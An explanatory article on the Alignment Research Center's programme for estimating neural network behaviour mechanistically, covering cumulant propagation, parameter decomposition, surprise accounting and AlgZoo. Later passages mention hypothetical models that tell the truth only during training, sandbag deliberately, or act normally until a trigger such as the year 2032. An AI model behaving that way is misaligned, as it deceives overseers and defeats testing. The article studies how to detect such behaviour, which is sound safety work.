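Knowing that good advice exists is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, "train and explain". In it, a training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$ into weights $T(s)$. The seed fixes the starting weights and every random choice made in training. Under this version, for every $T$ there is an explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same seed into advice $E(s)$ in at most a constant multiple of the time $T$ takes. The error condition averages over seeds as well as contexts.

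$E$ is meant to follow training step by step, adding to the advice as structure forms in the weights. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total computing time would double, which ARC would consider well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

The estimator doesn't have to check the advice it is given. This differs greatly from the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, where a false explanation can never produce a false bound. ARC defends the lack of checking with the example of a training algorithm that tries a huge number of weight settings and keeps one whose average output is unusual purely by luck. An explaining algorithm with access to the search could report this luck but could not give a short proof of it. ARC says that an estimator that had to verify its advice would take longer by a factor of the number of weights, and doubts that this would be feasible in practice.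 People who rely on the estimate therefore have to trust the algorithm that produced the advice, based on a guarantee that holds on average over training runs.

### What "mechanistic" means

The third condition has no formal definition, as ARC acknowledges. Loosely, an estimator is mechanistic if it deduces the average output from the network's structure, whereas sampling generalizes from examples. Suppose the advice supports only a default estimate of 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, keeping the default of 0 for the other inputs because it has no structural reason to treat them as similar. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, and the estimator may return 1 once it has that explanation.

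Without the third condition, the principle would be almost trivial, because an estimator could ignore the advice and sample, which by definition takes the allowed time and has the allowed error on average. The third condition depends on a word that nobody has defined, so nobody can prove or refute the conjecture in full generality as it stands.

It can still guide research, because researchers can usually agree on whether a particular algorithm samples. ARC's rough test is whether the algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom inputs. Some cases are borderline. For some activation functions, Wu and colleagues estimate a one-dimensional integral by evaluating a function at 100 fixed points, which they concede is arguably not mechanistic. Such cases matter little when an estimator is much more accurate than sampling with the same compute. Plain sampling can't achieve that, so the result is informative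 whatever the definition turns out to be. The definition matters most when an algorithm only just matches sampling, which is all the principle guarantees.

### Propagation through a small layer

ARC's main mechanistic method describes the distribution of a network's activations by a few summary numbers and works out how each layer changes them. Nobody has to run the network on any input. The versions differ in which numbers they track:

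- **Mean propagation** tracks each unit's average, along with a measure of how much the units vary.
- **Covariance propagation** also tracks how each pair of units varies together.
- **Cumulant propagation** extends this to groups of three or more.

Cumulants are a family of statistics that starts with the mean, followed by the variances and covariances at second order. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. Leaving them out is a form of the presumption of independence, since it assumes no relations beyond those already tracked.

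A network with one input is enough to show the difference. Let $p$ come from a standard normal distribution, and let the first layer compute

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(p),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-p),$$

as ARC's handmade network does with its first number. A further unit computes $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1)$. Here $h_1+h_2$ is just the absolute value of $p$, so we can calculate the exact average of $u$, which is 0.167. The propagation methods have to get there without noticing this.

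Each of the two hidden units has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The input to the last ReLU, $h_1+h_2-1$, therefore has an average of $0.399+0.399-1\approx-0.202$. Mean propagation treats the two units as unrelated, so it adds their variances to get 0.682. It then approximates the input to the ReLU as normal with this average and variance, which gives an average output of 0.238.

But $h_1$ and $h_2$ are dependent, since one of them is always zero. Their product is therefore always zero, and their covariance is $0-0.399^2\approx-0.159$. This makes the variance of the sum $0.682-2(0.159)\approx0.363$, and the same calculation with this variance gives 0.153.

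The remaining error comes from pretending that the sum is normal. It is lopsided, because an absolute value can't be negative but can be large. Its third cumulant, the average cubed distance from the mean, is $\kappa_3\approx0.218$. The correction is

$$\frac{\kappa_3}{6}\,\widehat{\phi}_3\approx\frac{0.218}{6}\times0.348\approx0.013,$$

where $\widehat{\phi}_3$ is a constant that depends on the ReLU and on the normal distribution used in its place. The estimate is now 0.165.

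| Method | Estimated average of $u$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean propagation | 0.238 | 0.071 |
| With the covariance | 0.153 | −0.014 |
| With the third cumulant | 0.165 | −0.001 |
| Exact value | 0.167 | |

This accuracy takes more computation, because a layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million groups of three. Wu and colleagues also use a formula for covariances that takes less computation than the exact calculation above. It works well when the units are weakly related, as they are in wide random networks, but would be inaccurate for $h_1$ and $h_2$.

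### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues (2026) carried out the first substantial test of the programme by applying cumulant propagation to untrained networks with random weights. Each network has $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network on normally distributed inputs.

The method works well on random weights because each unit in a wide layer adds up many small contributions, so its input is close to normal and the higher cumulants are small. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order $K$, its squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$ as the layer width $n$ grows. With $K=3$, doubling the width should divide the squared error by eight.

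An approximate formula for the covariance between two different units causes little error in a wide network, because that covariance is small. But a unit's own variance doesn't shrink with width, and neither does the error from applying the same formula to it, so Wu and colleagues calculate such terms separately and more exactly. When they removed this refinement and a related one, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

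#### The theoretical gain

For a fixed depth, sampling needs time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$. The best algorithm in the paper needs time proportional to

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which is less by a factor of $n$. It gets this gain by storing the higher cumulants in a compressed form. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, and it requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most of order $1/n^2$, so it concerns fairly precise estimates. Wu and colleagues believe that it extends to ReLU, but for ReLU they have only experiments.

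#### Tests at width 256

The experiments compare squared error with the number of arithmetic operations. To approximate the true averages, the researchers ran each network on $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) random inputs. For networks with width 256 and four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude in the number of operations, usually by a factor of 10 to 100. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) reports that some of them reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

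The algorithm's advantage over sampling depends heavily on the number of layers. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a factor of 1,000. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The researchers conjecture that its squared error is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, so with $K=3$ a network twice as deep could have eight times the squared error. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. The researchers don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones as the required precision increases.

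#### Rare events

Wu and colleagues also replaced the last ReLU in the four-layer networks with a threshold, so that each output is 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of crossing the threshold. The algorithm used about as much arithmetic as sampling with $N=5{,}695$ inputs. For probabilities below $1/N$, or about 0.00018, sampling does worse than guessing zero.

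The algorithm's relative error was below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$, which is about two in a million. It remained the best method tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$. At lower probabilities, no method was much better than guessing zero.

Part of this advantage comes from assuming a smooth distribution. In one comparison, the researchers used samples to measure the mean, variance and third cumulant of the input to the threshold, then used those values to calculate the probability of crossing it. This also beat guessing zero, though it was less accurate than propagating the cumulants from the weights. Extrapolating from a nearly normal distribution is reasonable for a random network. But a trained network could contain a mechanism that produces a rare output in an entirely different way, and that mechanism might barely affect the first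 three cumulants.

#### Operations and actual running time

The savings above are in arithmetic operations. Measured by running time, the algorithm still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but its performance relative to sampling was generally worse than by operation count, and the Alignment Research Center's summary says it is often slower than sampling. The program spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which the researchers wrote in unoptimized Python. Their count also omits some duplicated work that the program does but that better code would avoid. They expect faster code to close most of the gap, but have not yet written it.

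### Trained networks

The larger gap is between random weights and trained ones. Training can make a particular high-order relation among units important, and an algorithm that keeps only the low-order cumulants would drop it. The Alignment Research Center compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the advice after each training step, so that it always lists the relations the algorithm has to track.

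In one proposal, the advice describes a more structured random process that could plausibly have produced the trained weights, and the algorithm treats the weights as random apart from that structure. ARC doesn't think its first version of this idea works exactly as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its weights in a way that is practically impossible to reverse, and the useful structure could then be in the scrambled version.

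ARC has made some progress on partly trained networks. By late 2025 it was studying networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training sets only the weights that lead out of that layer. Cumulant propagation is unsuitable there because the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial in its inputs and puts the polynomial's coefficients in the advice. The cumulants of the output are then an infinite sum built from those coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can approximate the sum within the available time. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC had only a partial solution.

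Wu and colleagues also made a first attempt at training on these estimates instead of samples. They used gradient descent on the estimated loss to train a random network of width 8 to imitate another of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights are no longer random once training begins.

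In August 2026 Paul Christiano wrote that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that explaining its AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A commenter replied that he had already computed the accuracy of the 432-weight model from its weights, and that the result agreed with sampling to six decimal places. His code was private. Even with a billion random sequences, the typical sampling error would be about 0.000007, so a separate calculation would match to six places only by luck.

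### Christiano's two bets

Christiano made that assessment in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, the post in which he announced that he was coming back as executive director. The post says that ARC's plan rests mainly on two bets:

1. All computational phenomena have good explanations.
2. It is tractable to find such explanations for the behaviour of neural networks.

Christiano thinks the first is "very likely" to be true. In essentially every case where a result has been surprising, such as in a simulation of billiard balls or a count of primes, people have eventually understood the mechanism well enough for their analysis to roughly agree with the experiment. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a belief of this kind the "no coincidence principle". Neural networks are the exception so far. For example, nobody can analyse GPT-5.6 to predict how often it will solve a certain type of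 maths problem, although the rate is easy to measure. Christiano thinks networks differ from the earlier cases only in complexity.

The second bet, which he puts at "less than 50-50", is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found thousands of phenomena by hand and could reliably explain them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated ones, and ARC hopes that it could find their explanations too. This analogy is weaker than the one behind the first bet, because the patterns people find are simple enough for people to notice, and that simplicity may also make them easier to explain. What gradient descent finds need not be that simple. The 432-weight network, for instance, has been much harder to explain than to train.

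Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of models trained on real-world data, automatically and efficiently, and to use those explanations to make estimates that sampling can't provide. He also says that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

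#### What critics said

One commenter called the plan a bet on P=NP, the claim that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think the claim is false. Christiano answered that the plan might well fail but had nothing to do with P=NP. He didn't elaborate, but a possible reason is that in the "train and explain" version, ARC's explaining algorithm would be given the random seed and every step of training. Results like those of Adolfi and colleagues concern the difficulty of finding structure in a finished network, so they don't apply directly to this version, though that doesn't show that following the training run is enough.

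Another reader asked what anyone would learn from an explanation of a chess program if no human could read the explanation. Christiano replied that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. The explanation would never contain a statement that the program was not trying, but the estimated chance of winning should fall in games where the program deliberately played badly, because the explanation has to include whatever makes trying lead to winning.

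That answer depends on having a precise question, as there is for winning at chess. A third critic argued that alignment is not precisely defined, because whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on what they wanted, what they misunderstood and who else is affected. The critic doubted that any analysis of a model's computation could recover those facts. Christiano concedes part of the point in his replies to similar questions. ARC is working first on phenomena with exact definitions, and for properties that people can't define directly, he has "some thoughts" but "far from a complete story".

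The inputs raise a similar problem. Christiano says that nobody can formally describe the real world without machine learning. ARC would therefore have to learn hypotheses about the world from data before it could deduce how a network behaves there, and those hypotheses would also have to hold in new situations.

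## Measuring how much of a network has been explained

Counting the neurons or weights an explanation covers is a poor measure of how much of the network it explains, because some hardly affect the output and others affect nearly all of it. One better measure is how much of the network's performance remains when the explanation replaces it. Another is how short a description of the network the explanation allows. ARC instead asks how surprising the network's performance still is to someone who has the explanation.

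### Recovered performance

Let $L_M$ be the network's average loss, $L_E$ the loss when researchers run the explanation in its place, and $L_0$ the loss of some uninformed baseline. The share of performance recovered is

$$\frac{L_0-L_E}{L_0-L_M}.$$

For a whole language model, this share tends to make an explanation look better than it is. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into about 10,000 simple parts, then ran the model with only the parts that seemed necessary for each piece of text. The intact model has a loss of 2.71. Guessing uniformly among the 50,277 tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary would give $\ln 50{,}277\approx10.83$, which serves as $L_0$ in the table. The last column gives a stricter measure, pretraining compute recovered, which is the fraction of its training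 that the original model had completed when its loss equaled the reduced version's.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of loss recovered | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All the parts together | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
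| Only parts with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The version in the last row recovers 96% of the loss but is no better than the original model after 8% of its training. Loss falls quickly at first, while a model learns which words are common, and then very slowly while it learns nearly everything else. The last few percent of the loss can therefore reflect most of what makes the model worth explaining. The percentage recovered also depends on the baseline. If $L_0$ were the loss of a crude language model, say 5, the same version would recover only 86%.

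Few researchers report the stricter figure. Bushnaq and colleagues know of one other case, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced one layer of GPT-4. They warn that such comparisons assume both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

An average also hides which inputs the explanation gets wrong. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and an explanation that ignores arithmetic adds 5 to the loss on those tokens. The average loss rises by only 0.005, so the explanation still recovers 99.9%. Other summary figures have the same problem. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* gives a token accuracy of 59% for a replacement model like the one Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude, but a reader can't tell from that number alone whether the misses are rare names or every step of some important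 kind of reasoning.

### Description length

According to the minimum description length principle, the best hypothesis is the one that lets us write down the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed for the hypothesis itself. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the quantity to minimize as

$$|H|+|D:H|,$$

where $|H|$ is the length of the hypothesis and $|D:H|$ is the length of the data for someone who already has the hypothesis. It is easy to undercount the first term. A network could in principle store an entire body of text in the digits of a single weight, so counting the weights that aren't zero, or adding up their sizes, can miss most of the information.

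A sparse autoencoder gives a short description of a network's activations by listing only the few active features and their strengths. Naming one feature out of 16 million takes about 24 bits. But enlarging the dictionary of features tends to produce ever finer features, an effect called feature splitting. This can happen even when the layer under study only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the number of features may depend more on the dictionary's size than on anything in the network.

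*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed describing the weights instead, based on the idea that a network doesn't need all of its mechanisms on every input. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue may be scattered over several layers, but we should be able to remove them without changing the output on a text about something else.

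Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats the full list of weights $\theta$ as one long vector and writes it as a sum of vectors of the same length, called components. It trains the components to satisfy three requirements:

- The components add up to $\theta$.
- As few of them as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input. The method estimates how much each component matters to the output, keeps the top $k$, and trains those to match the original network.
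- Each component is simple, meaning that it involves few layers and its matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one is the simplest kind. It reads a single number from its input and writes a multiple of one fixed vector.

#### What it recovered on toy models

The easiest test is a network that receives five numbers, most of them zero, squeezes them into two hidden activations and tries to rebuild the original five. It computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$, where $W$ has two rows and five columns. Training can arrange the columns like the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose that each column has length 1 and each bias is −0.31. For the input $(1,0,0,0,0)$, the values before the bias are

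$$W^\top Wx\approx(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31),$$

and after the bias and ReLU the output is $(0.69,0,0,0,0)$. If we set the other four columns of $W$ to zero, the output is exactly the same. The network uses only the first column on this input, so the right decomposition has one component per column, and the method found those five components.

It also worked, apart from small errors, on a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and on a version with the neurons spread over two layers. However, each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the method succeeded only for a narrow range of settings. One of these settings is $k$, the number of components a typical input needs, which nobody knows in advance for a real model.

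Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both obstacles. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts $U_cV_c^\top$, and train a small function to predict the importance $g_c(x)$ of each part on input $x$, from 0 to 1. They then multiply each part by a random number $m_c$ between $g_c(x)$ and 1 and run the network with the result. Apart from an auxiliary term, the quantity to minimize for a network with one matrix $W$ is

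$$\Big\|W-\sum_c U_cV_c^\top\Big\|^2+\beta_1\,D\big(f(x\mid W'),\,f(x\mid W)\big)+\beta_3\sum_c|g_c(x)|^p,$$

where $W'=\sum_c m_cU_cV_c^\top$, $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and the constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_3$ set the balance. The last term pushes every importance towards 0. A part with an importance of 0 can lose any fraction of its strength at random, so the middle term keeps its importance up if the network really needs it.

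On the pentagon network, the new method's parts matched the true columns in direction to three decimal places and in length to within about 1%, whereas the older method made its parts about 10% too short. The researchers also inserted a matrix that leaves the two hidden activations unchanged. The new method described this matrix with two of its 20 available parts, the fewest that can add up to it. The older method failed on the modified network.

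The two methods gave different results for the network with 100 functions. Both split its first matrix into 100 parts, one per function. The older method also split the second matrix into 100 parts, but the newer one found a single block that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think the older method's result came from a bad choice of $k$, which is plausible. But they had been unsure what the right answer was for that matrix, so the ground truth was partly debatable even in a toy model built for testing.

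#### A small language model

The 10,000 parts in the table above came from a successor method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD decomposed 24 of the model's matrices, which contain about 28 million of its 67 million weights. On average, the model needs 205 parts per token, about 2% of those in use.

Each part takes either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to write down, depending on the matrix. The 205 parts for a single token therefore take fewer than 800,000 numbers, which is a short description of what the model uses on that token. The full catalogue takes between 15 and 38 million, roughly as many as the weights it describes, so it is not a short description of the model.

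A short description for each input is not enough either. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a deliberately bad decomposition that has a separate component for every training text, chosen so that this component alone produces the network's output on that text. Each output then needs only one component, but the decomposition is a lookup table that someone could build without looking at the network's internals. VPD excludes it by requiring that the unneeded components make no difference in any combination, including when some of them stay in. In the lookup table, leaving in the component for a different text would generally ruin the output.

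The same requirement offers a way to combine explanations, which separate circuits lack. If a set of parts $S_1$ is enough for input $x_1$, and $S_2$ is enough for $x_2$, then their union should work for both:

$$f(x_1\mid S_1)\approx f(x_1\mid S_1\cup S_2),\qquad f(x_2\mid S_2)\approx f(x_2\mid S_1\cup S_2).$$

So far the requirement holds only loosely. VPD searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded parts, and the damage is measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the damaged model's predicted probabilities are from the original's. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of these parts completely change the output. The researchers expect to improve on this but don't want perfect robustness. An adversary can add up tiny interactions between parts that really are irrelevant, much as the worst case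 in a compact proof adds up noise, so requiring perfect robustness would rule out good explanations. The researchers don't have a firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

They also acknowledge that VPD minimizes a proxy. It looks for a short description of the weights that the model uses, but understanding requires a short description of what those weights compute when they interact through the non-linear steps. Nobody has a general measure of how simple such a computation is.

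### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) introduced a measure that starts from a particular fact, such as a network's accuracy, and asks how much of a coincidence it still seems. An event with probability $P$ carries $-\log_2P$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. If we expected a network to guess between two answers and it got 1,000 in a row right, that would be 1,000 bits. An explanation can remove this surprise, but it relies on facts about the weights, and each fact that could have turned out otherwise adds some surprise of its own:

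$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting it. For example, someone who searches blindly through $2^{40}$ random networks can expect to find one with a 40-bit coincidence, and there is nothing more to explain about the coincidence. If the total is much higher than the search can account for, the explanation has probably missed a reason.

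This differs from describing the weights as briefly as possible, because only facts that bear on the accuracy count.

#### Forty bits for ten weights

In AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026, each network is named by its number of hidden units and its sequence length, so the trained ten-weight network is $M_{2,2}$. It receives two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and should pick the smaller. Let $\Delta$ be its second logit minus its first. The network is right if $\Delta$ is negative when $q>p$ and positive when $p>q$.

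ARC first rescales the hidden units so that the two input weights become 1 and −1, which doesn't change the function and uses no bits. It then checks the signs of all ten weights, which match those of the handmade network, and whether the absolute value of each of the four hidden-to-hidden weights is larger or smaller than 1. The answers to these 14 yes-or-no questions take 14 bits.

Because the network has no biases and its only non-linear step is ReLU, the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges that meet at the origin. The checks so far imply that there are six wedges, and that in each of them

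$$\Delta=a_1p-a_2q$$

for some positive constants $a_1$ and $a_2$. In four of the wedges it is enough to know which constant is larger. Where both numbers are positive and $q$ is well above $p$, for instance, $a_2>a_1$ guarantees that $\Delta$ is negative. That takes four comparisons, or 4 bits.

The other two wedges contain the line $p=q$, one on the positive side and one on the negative side. In these wedges the network is accurate only if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are almost equal, and they do agree to about one part in $2^{11}$. A match that close would be a coincidence of 11 bits, so the two wedges contribute 22 bits in total.

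| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Which constant is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of the constants in two wedges | 22 |
| Surprise left given the explanation | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

The explanation also predicts how often the network fails. Its answer changes where $a_1p=a_2q$, a line whose slope differs from 1 by about $2^{-11}$. A small change in slope near 1 turns a line by half that amount, so in each of the two wedges there is a sliver of wrong answers with an angle of about $2^{-12}$. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, which gives an error rate of

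$$\frac{2\times2^{-12}}{2\pi}=\frac{1}{2\pi\cdot2^{11}}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This agrees closely with the measured rate and takes only a handful of operations, where sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly no more than the optimization that went into the network, since it probably took optimization to make the constants so nearly equal. It is therefore fairly comfortable calling $M_{2,2}$ fully understood. But the count isn't unique. In the four outer wedges, only one hidden unit is active at the end, and $a_1/a_2$ is the size of one hidden-to-hidden weight. The earlier checks had already compared that size with 1, so one could arguably leave out those 4 bits. A sign also counts as exactly one bit only if both signs seemed equally likely beforehand, and there is no agreed way to choose such expectations.

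### From 32 weights to 432

ARC accepts the brute-force method of checking every wedge only because $M_{2,2}$ is so small. The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the checks would soon require more bits than the weights contain. At 32 bits per weight, the 432-weight network contains 13,824 bits, which is an upper limit on the optimization that went into it.

The next network, $M_{4,3}$, has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC noticed that parts of it are approximately mirror images, so a single check can cover several pieces. ARC produced two estimates of the accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. Both estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is for $M_{2,2}$. The analysis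 also led to a handmade network that does the same task with 99.99% accuracy.

For the 432-weight network, $M_{16,10}$, the researchers looked for features. After finding that units 2 and 4 keep track of the running maximum, they identified three more units, each of which holds the difference between a maximum and the latest number. In two of them, the maximum leaves out one earlier number. All three results follow from the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)=\max(a,b)-b$. After the sequence (5, 3, 8, 2), they hold approximately these values:

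- Unit 7 holds the maximum of all the numbers minus the latest one, $8-2=6$.
- Unit 6 leaves out the 8 and holds $\max(5,3,2)-2=3$.
- Unit 1 leaves out the 3 and holds $\max(5,8,2)-2=6$.

Leaving out the 8 lowers the value from 6 to 3, which shows that 8 is the largest number. Adding the latest number, 2, back to the 3 gives 5, the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

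The handmade network is a good test of recovered performance. If it replaces the trained network and random guessing is the baseline, it recovers $(99-10)/(95.3-10)$, or 104%. But nobody has matched most of the trained network's units to units in the handmade one. The five identified units have few strong connections, whereas most of the other eleven are densely connected. ARC also never worked out how the errors in its approximations add up, and these errors get worse for the more complicated units. Most importantly, ARC could not use its findings to produce a good estimate of the 95.3%.

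### ARC's challenge

ARC asked other researchers for a method that estimates the accuracy of $M_{16,10}$ from its weights, with an error no larger than sampling gives for the same amount of computation. Running the network on 10,000 random sequences takes about 29 million multiplications and typically gives an error of 0.2 percentage points, so a method that uses as many multiplications would have to do at least as well. Because one correct answer could be luck, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Testing the method on networks trained from different random starts would be better but would take more computation.

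Readers of the post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, worked on the puzzle. One of them, replying to ARC, found that the inputs that units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous hidden state are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula explained 99.2% of the variance, though only about 95% in some cases. The reader called it far from a complete explanation. It left out most of the units and didn't explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

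Another reader, Keane, found that the network is right 100% of the time when all inputs except the two largest are set to zero. In that case, the hidden state follows a spiral from step to step, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. An offset about a quarter of the size distinguishes the largest number from the second-largest. Keane also found that removing almost any unit greatly reduces the network's accuracy.

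Someone replied to ask whether Keane could use this to estimate the accuracy, by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then showed that once we know which ReLUs are active at each step, the remaining steps combine into a single matrix, and analysed those matrices for different positions of the two numbers. This was real progress on the mechanism, but it still didn't give an estimate of the accuracy. Someone who understood the spiral perfectly would predict 100% accuracy, because the network makes no errors in the simplified setting. Its 4.7% error rate must come from the eight smaller numbers that Keane had removed.

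Nobody seems to have published a method that meets the challenge. The commenter who told Christiano about his own calculation kept the code private, and a figure for one network would not pass the test with noisy copies. ARC has since opened a contest for estimates of this kind, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds, but the contest starts with random networks. AIcrowd, which runs it with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

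### Whether the standard is too strict

A partial explanation is enough for many purposes. An engineer who wants to change one behaviour doesn't need to explain all of a network's accuracy. Bushnaq and colleagues changed how their language model predicts emoticons by editing a single part by hand, although their reduced models recovered at most 27% of the pretraining compute. They suggest testing whether an explanation still holds under the changes someone is likely to make, on the inputs that person cares about.

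Surprise accounting also works for weaker claims, such as that $M_{2,2}$ is right at least 99% of the time. For this claim, the two constants only need to agree to one part in $2^4$ in each of the two wedges, which contributes 8 bits instead of 22 and lowers the total from 40 to 26. The other 14 bits in the full explanation's total come from explaining 99.99% accuracy rather than 99%.

But some people want to understand a network precisely because of that last fraction. Christiano's post *Returning to ARC* gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. An explanation of why its answers are accurate in training should include that condition, and so predict that accuracy will drop outside training. An explanation that recovered 99% of the model's performance in training could omit the condition, because the simpler explanation that the model always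 tells the truth predicts the same answers there.

ARC gives full understanding a lower priority than matching sampling, which it considers easier and more relevant to estimating rare events. It calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. It still defends using tiny networks, arguing that large language models can easily do the same tasks, so fully understanding AlgZoo is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding those models.

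That argument is reasonable for explaining a whole language model, but a partial explanation of a large model doesn't necessarily have to wait. $M_{16,10}$ may be unusually hard to explain for its size, because it seems to depend on nearly all of its 16 hidden units all the time. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed uses about 2% of its parts on a given token, which makes it easier to study one mechanism at a time. But it has about 10,000 parts, and nobody has yet deduced its loss from them.

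## Statements that could justify trust

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a statement that covers untested inputs, though not a full explanation of the model. After release, the model will receive far more inputs than anyone can test, and some will come from people trying to make it misbehave.

### What a million clean tests establish

Suppose a developer draws $N$ inputs at random from a distribution $D$ and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^N$. The largest rate that still gives a clean run 5% of the time solves

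$$(1-p)^N=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

After a million tests with no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million. That could still mean about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion tests with no failures.

Even this bound no longer holds if the inputs change after release. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists several ways that testing can miss a catastrophe. Users may explore inputs the testers never considered, or search for harmful ones with more resources than the testers had. An intelligent system may also deliberately behave well when it suspects it is in training. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032, and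 behaves normally until it finds them. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles to simulate 2032, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies between them.

Language models usually choose their words at random, so one harmless reply is weak evidence that other replies will be harmless, even to the same prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random and replied 10,000 times to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

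### "It never does X"

The strongest candidate is the claim that, for every $x$ in some set of inputs, the output $f_\theta(x)$ is not an instance of X. Making this precise requires defining the set of inputs, X, and how each word is selected from the model's probabilities. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so sampling from the whole distribution could produce any text, and the claim is then false for every X that consists of writing something. For such an X, the claim can be true only if the model always outputs the most likely word or unlikely words are excluded.

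When there are too many inputs to test one by one, only a proof can verify such a claim, and formal verification doesn't yet scale to full language models. Some such claims may never be practical to prove. The Alignment Research Center imagines a model that does something catastrophic exactly when its input satisfies a long logical formula, a list of conditions like "$x_1$ is true, or $x_3$ is false, or $x_4$ is true". Proving the model safe means proving that no input meets all the conditions at once, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for every formula.

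A rough estimate is much easier. A random input fails each condition with probability $1/8$, so if the conditions are independent, it meets all $C$ with probability $(7/8)^C$, or about 1.6 in a million for 100 conditions. This estimate is reasonable for a formula picked at random, but it is far too low if training selected the formula to have many solutions.

### "It does X with probability below p"

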